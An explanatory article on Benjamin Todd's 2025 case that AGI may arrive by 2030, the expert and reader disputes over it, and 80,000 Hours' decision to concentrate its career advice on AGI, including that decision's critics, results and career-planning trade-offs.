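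The mood was already changing when he published this. 80,000 Hours later added an update to its Substack version, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, on why many experts had suddenly begun to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid rise in AI's abilities driven by AI doing AI research. In July Wiblin partly withdrew his point about thinking time, because Redwood Research had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3 per cent of a human's even as the tasks got longer. His own timelines had shortened by about a year. In January he had thought fully automated AI research began to feel plausible in 2029 or 2030, but by July he thought it plausible in 2028.

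Todd described the slower path as "quite likely" just after the pessimistic period. In October he put the fast scenario first, after agents had improved and AI had solved many open maths problems. He had good reasons to change the emphasis, but the same swings in opinion may have affected him.

### The dispute over experts

Todd is more confident in an early arrival than most of the experts he has surveyed. He reviewed five groups in March 2025 and concluded only that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility. In the main article, he compares the situation to a plane that 30 per cent of experts think will explode, and argues that the other 70 per cent shouldn't convince anyone it's safe. That is a good argument for taking precautions, but it can't support a probability as high as 40 per cent.

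When Todd posted the article on the EA Forum in April 2025, a reader objected that it opened by citing the heads of AI companies, whose job is to attract investors. The reader wrote that nobody relies on Elon Musk to predict Tesla's future, or on tobacco companies to say whether smoking is safe. Todd replied that it seems reasonable to ask the car industry how fast cars will be in five years. He said he wouldn't defer to company heads or ignore them completely, and that his argument didn't depend on them. He also agreed that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past. Todd has a financial interest too. He told a reader who offered him a bet that his investments were already heavily exposed to short AGI timelines.

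Another reader asked why companies that expected AGI so soon had such modest revenue projections. OpenAI expected $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027. Todd admitted that OpenAI's figure was hard to reconcile with early AGI and suggested that the company thought investors wouldn't believe a higher one. Someone asked whether OpenAI was telling the truth when it predicted AGI soon and lying when its revenue projections implied otherwise. Todd answered that he didn't especially trust the company on either. The revenue projections turned out to be much too low. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at a rate of $47 billion a year.

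The most serious criticism was that Todd emphasized experts who agreed with him and played down those who didn't. He does have reasons for giving less weight to those who disagreed. The superforecasters, whose predictions predate ChatGPT, had already been wrong about training compute. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

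Still, the charge is partly fair. The survey question closest to Todd's concern was when AI could do the job of an AI researcher, and the median answer in 2023 was a 5 per cent chance by 2033. He reports this in his review but leaves it out of the main article. On the other hand, the same researchers gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by about 2032, meaning AI that can do every task, including AI research, so at least one of the two answers must be badly wrong.

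### Shorter and longer forecasts

In the fast scenario, Todd relies most on forecasts from the AI Futures Project. The group forecasts an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Todd summarises the group's view as an automated coder arriving between about 2027 and 2030, followed one to three years later by AI that is better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.

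In their second-quarter update for 2026, the forecasters made three separate estimates of the date, based on the coding speedup, revenue and time horizons. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known of them, got nearly the same date from all three. The forecasters also found that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*. If progress continued at 75 per cent of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo's colleague Brendan Halstead was more cautious. His version of the model gave a 70 per cent chance by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60 per cent to allow for problems the model might have left out. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation would push the dates back.

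Ege Erdil, who has worked at Epoch AI, wrote what Todd calls probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon. In early 2025 Erdil's median forecast was that it would take about 35 years, until around 2060, for economic growth to exceed 5 per cent for a couple of years in a row. That requires more than inventing the AI, since companies must also use it throughout the economy. His colleague Matthew Barnett thought it would take 15 or 20 years.

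Erdil is also the first author of the paper on GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation. Todd uses GATE to illustrate the view that AI will transform the economy through investment in chips and the automation of ordinary work, without an algorithmic loop. The model starts when AI can do 10 per cent of economically important tasks. On its default settings, the economy has doubled five years later and is growing by 20 per cent a year. Most of a 35-year wait would therefore have to come before AI reaches that starting point, or result from obstacles that the default settings leave out. So Erdil and Todd disagree much more about when AI will be able to do a broad range of work than about what happens afterwards.

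The philosopher Toby Ord accepts much of Todd's argument about bottlenecks. He agrees that companies can't keep increasing their compute by spending more and taking chips from other uses. But he doubts that anyone can tell how far AI still has to go. AI has beaten one benchmark after another, and each time people have found further abilities that it lacked, so there could be one more set of abilities to master or ten. Even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. Ord also thinks an intelligence explosion is credible but unlikely, because AI research involves choosing important problems and inventing new concepts as well as coding.

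In July 2026 Ord gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. His 80 per cent range runs from about three years away to more than 100. If the remaining 20 per cent is split equally between the two ends, he sees about a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by mid-2029, compared with Todd's 40 per cent for the fast scenario. Ord's higher threshold explains some of the gap. Most of the rest comes from Todd's greater confidence that current trends lead to AI that can do research, and that such AI would then speed up its own development.

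## The article and 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AGI

Niel Bowerman, chief executive of 80,000 Hours since January 2024, announced on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025 that the charity would now put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. His post, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, appeared the day before the article by Todd, who cofounded the charity.

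80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it also covered pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and global health. Its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, but only about 12 of the 38 episodes on its podcast's main feed in 2024 focused on AI.

80,000 Hours said it made the change because it thought that AGI by 2030 was plausible, that there was still time to influence the laws and norms around AI, and that it could help more people do so. In 2025 it planned to learn more about the risks, explain how people could reduce them, match people with jobs, work faster, and use more automation.

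80,000 Hours would keep its material on other causes online but feature it less prominently. The job board would still list other roles but set a higher bar for them, and readers could expect no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI. Staff would choose work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely it related to AI. Biosecurity could therefore still qualify, since AI might make engineered pandemics more likely. But the charity would do little or no research into careers in unrelated areas, and it encouraged others to start organisations to fill the gap.

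80,000 Hours also set a fairly high threshold for changing course again. It could reconsider if it learned something new about AI's likely path or about how much good the strategy was doing. It planned to identify the warning signs in advance and to revisit its priorities after 2025.

### What the article contributed

Bowerman didn't try to fully defend the claim that AGI might be near. He cited the Metaculus forecast, Epoch's work on the limits to scaling, the views of AI company insiders, and a review of the arguments by Zershaaneh Qureshi, who was about to join the staff. When a reader objected that the Metaculus definition leaves out long projects, he agreed that it was a mediocre proxy for AGI. He had included the forecast mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

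He promised a fuller case in a new guide to AGI careers, and Todd's article was the guide's first chapter. 80,000 Hours replaced the list of evidence with a link to the article in the website version of the announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. The article became the public argument for a decision the charity had already made. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff, wrote that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the issue for more than a year.

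The two versions of the announcement now give different dates. The forum version still describes AGI as plausible "by 2030". The website had the same wording through January 2026, but 80,000 Hours changed it to "within the next decade" after a year in which many people's timelines had lengthened. In a footnote, the charity says it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely, though it gives neither period more than a 50 per cent chance. Todd's October 2026 estimates make the earlier period more likely, although his categories don't match the charity's exactly.

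In a strategy statement from May 2026, 80,000 Hours gives an even later date, expecting AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. But it chose a conservative date so that the document wouldn't need frequent updates, and it asks readers not to treat the date as its current view.

Readers also questioned whether the article had any practical use. One wrote on the EA Forum that its most straightforward use seemed to be betting on futures rather than improving the future. Todd replied that the guide was for new audiences and that, in his experience, people are most likely to take AI risk seriously once they believe powerful AI might arrive soon. He acknowledged that the article might also interest people in AGI who would speed it up, but he expected the guide to increase the number of people working on safety by a much larger proportion.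 He gave no data for either claim.

Elmore (2025), who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, made a broader complaint in *Enough about AI timelines*. She argued that people had known enough to act for at least two years and should choose plans that work whenever AGI arrives. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 for faster but worse ones. Todd agreed that nobody should revise their plans every month, but he thought most of the world hadn't heard the case for short timelines, and that many effective altruists should reconsider plans they had made before timelines shortened between 2022 and 2024. Elmore replied that she hadn't been thinking of him, and that planning a career was one of the better reasons to consider timelines.

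### Objections to the change

Many readers feared that effective altruism would lose its most accessible entry point. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, more than any other answer. Rocky, a forum user, wrote that smaller projects couldn't quickly replace 80,000 Hours' reputation and search rankings, and wanted it to launch the AGI work under a separate name. An organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending new students to 80,000 Hours for advice.

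Another reader pointed out that a broad site can also bring people to AI. He had discovered effective altruism while looking for a career that did good, and would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, and in the previous year he had donated more to AI than to any other cause.

Staff accepted that the change would have a downside. Messinger called it "definitely a hit" to the number of people entering the movement, but thought it was worth it. Arden Koehler, who leads the website team, said the audience might shrink but that the new message could attract others, such as older people who respond to urgency. Her team had considered a separate website, but building an audience for one would take time. Bowerman said the charity's purpose was to help solve pressing problems, not to recruit effective altruists.

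Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts of the 80,000 Hours podcast, expected about 80 per cent of its episodes over the next two years to be about AI. At the 2024 rate of 38 episodes a year, that would leave about eight a year on everything else, down from 26.

Some readers also complained about how the charity had made the decision. A newcomer to the forum thought the change might be justified but was uneasy about the lack of transparency and community input. Another reader would have liked more notice. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, said the charity had announced the strategy publicly partly so that others could assess it and coordinate their own plans. Conor Barnes had talked to many people about how the job board should adapt. Neither step consulted the community on the decision itself, although an independent charity isn't obliged to do that.

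A more fundamental criticism was that 80,000 Hours now treated its search for the best causes as finished. Koehler replied that people and organisations always have to choose an intermediate goal on the way to doing good. In its 2026 strategy, the charity still calls itself cause-neutral and says its work would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem. But it's less likely to discover that another cause has become more important if it hardly researches careers in other areas.

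Short timelines alone don't justify the strategy. One critic, who worked on AI full-time, pointed out that AGI had come to seem closer, but it hadn't become clear whether the danger was greater. He also argued that ranking existential risk above animal welfare or global health requires giving great weight to the distant future. Koehler thought the risks were high enough to support that ranking without an extreme view, though it might require some concern for people who don't exist yet. Todd's article can't settle this dispute, because it is about when AGI might arrive.

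Geoffrey Miller objected that he saw no credible way for AGI to go well. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop it rather than encourage talented people to join AI companies. Koehler answered that work on a pause was within the new strategy's scope, but she was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to give up such a profitable technology.

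If AI stalls, 80,000 Hours could lose credibility. Koehler accepted this, adding that slower progress would probably be worse for the charity's impact but better for the world. She promised that the charity would be open about its uncertainty. In its newsletter that June, 80,000 Hours (2025) followed the case for AGI by 2030 with reasons it might take longer, and told subscribers there was a good chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by then.

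A forum user, untanglerfish, wanted the charity to commit in advance to returning to its broader focus if, for example, AI investment fell below a stated amount or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement had mentioned looking for warning signs, but neither it nor the 2026 strategy gives any such threshold. Critics might want one because the forecast changed from "by 2030" to "within the next decade" while the strategy stayed the same. But a five-year delay wouldn't refute the case for working on AI now, so a useful threshold would have to measure whether progress had stalled, not just whether AGI had arrived by a given date.

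### What followed

In a September 2025 review of its work since 2023, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the change had gone well internally. It said that staff seemed more energetic and that the website team had written about dangers other than power-seeking AI systems, including AI-enabled power grabs. The charity warned that keeping the review short had made it more positive.

The new video team had the most visible success. Its first long video, about the *AI 2027* scenario, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review and more than 10 million by May 2026. Largely because of video, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on the charity's content in 2025 as in all of 2024, though those hours don't measure how many people changed careers.

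The figures below come from the same review, except for the 181 later job board placements, which are from 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025.

| Programme | 2024 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 375,000 hours of listening and viewing | An annual rate of 560,000 hours by June 2025 |
| Advising | 1,317 calls | About 1,400 calls expected in 2025 |
| Headhunting | 129 searches for candidates | 100 searches in the second quarter of 2025 alone |
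| Job board | 142 known placements | About 181 more placements found in a later survey |

It's hard to credit the new strategy with much of this. The charity had restarted headhunting in 2023, decided in mid-2024 to create a video team, and begun putting the podcast on video in late 2024. The job board figures also come from different counts. In the later survey, applicants from the board made up about 21 per cent of the top candidates at the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, but the board was sending more weak candidates than before.

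Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours' headhunting team ran 491 searches but learned of only 24 placements in which it had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. Automation then cut the human work on each search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of 2025, however, the team had decided that a few excellent searches were worth more than many good ones, and was focusing on searches done by people with help from AI. In a summer 2026 job advertisement, 80,000 Hours said that about half the people who eventually got the jobs had never been in its database.

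The charity had grown to 50 staff by early 2026 and wanted many more. Asked why it hadn't expanded sooner, Koehler blamed cautious hiring and several changes of chief executive, and said the slow growth had probably been a mistake. The charity has published little about its results since then. In September 2026, the most recent entry on 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* page was the update for the second half of 2025.

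### Planning a career without knowing the date

Todd summarised the careers guide in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. He argued that only a few thousand people worked full-time on the risks, although there were hundreds of relevant jobs, many of them non-technical. He advised people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then start applying. Most people starting their careers would first need one to three years to build skills.

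Todd expected unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrived, so he told readers to plan for the next 4 to 15 years as a whole. He thought a year of training that made someone 30 per cent more productive was probably worthwhile. If the person contributes nothing during that year and all years matter equally, the training makes up for the lost year about four years and four months after it starts. Over 15 years, it raises their total contribution by 21 per cent.

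Todd developed the point in his book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*, which Penguin Random House published in May 2026. The book is a new edition of the charity's general career guide, with two added chapters on AI. Todd intends its methods to be useful to people who choose other causes.

That month he discussed the book on the charity's podcast with Qureshi, by then one of its hosts. In February, some of the forecasters he most respected had told him there was a 10 per cent chance that AI would automate AI research within the year. Even so, he told listeners that most people shouldn't plan as if only the next three years mattered.

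Todd thinks each person's help will count for more if AGI arrives very soon, because the world will be less prepared and fewer people will be working on the problem. But a student may not have graduated by 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much. His compromise is to aim for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts.

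His October probabilities, 40 per cent for the fast scenario and 30 per cent for the medium one, allow a rough comparison. Suppose a student could become ten times as effective by preparing for the medium scenario, but would then be too late for the fast one. Preparing has an expected value of 3 (30 per cent of 10), compared with 0.4 (40 per cent of 1) for concentrating on the fast scenario. The student should prepare unless the same work would matter more than 7.5 times as much in the fast scenario as in the medium one. For an experienced official who could become only 20 per cent more effective, preparing has an expected value of 0.36 (30 per cent of 1.2), so acting now is slightly better even if the work matters equally in both scenarios.

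In practice the choice is less stark, because a job in the field is often also the best way to learn. Todd says some people have moved into AI work within months, but that many of the jobs are very competitive. Those who can't get one can donate, help build political support for a pause, or spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. He recommends a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer, though he thinks five years spent learning about AI would probably not set anyone back.
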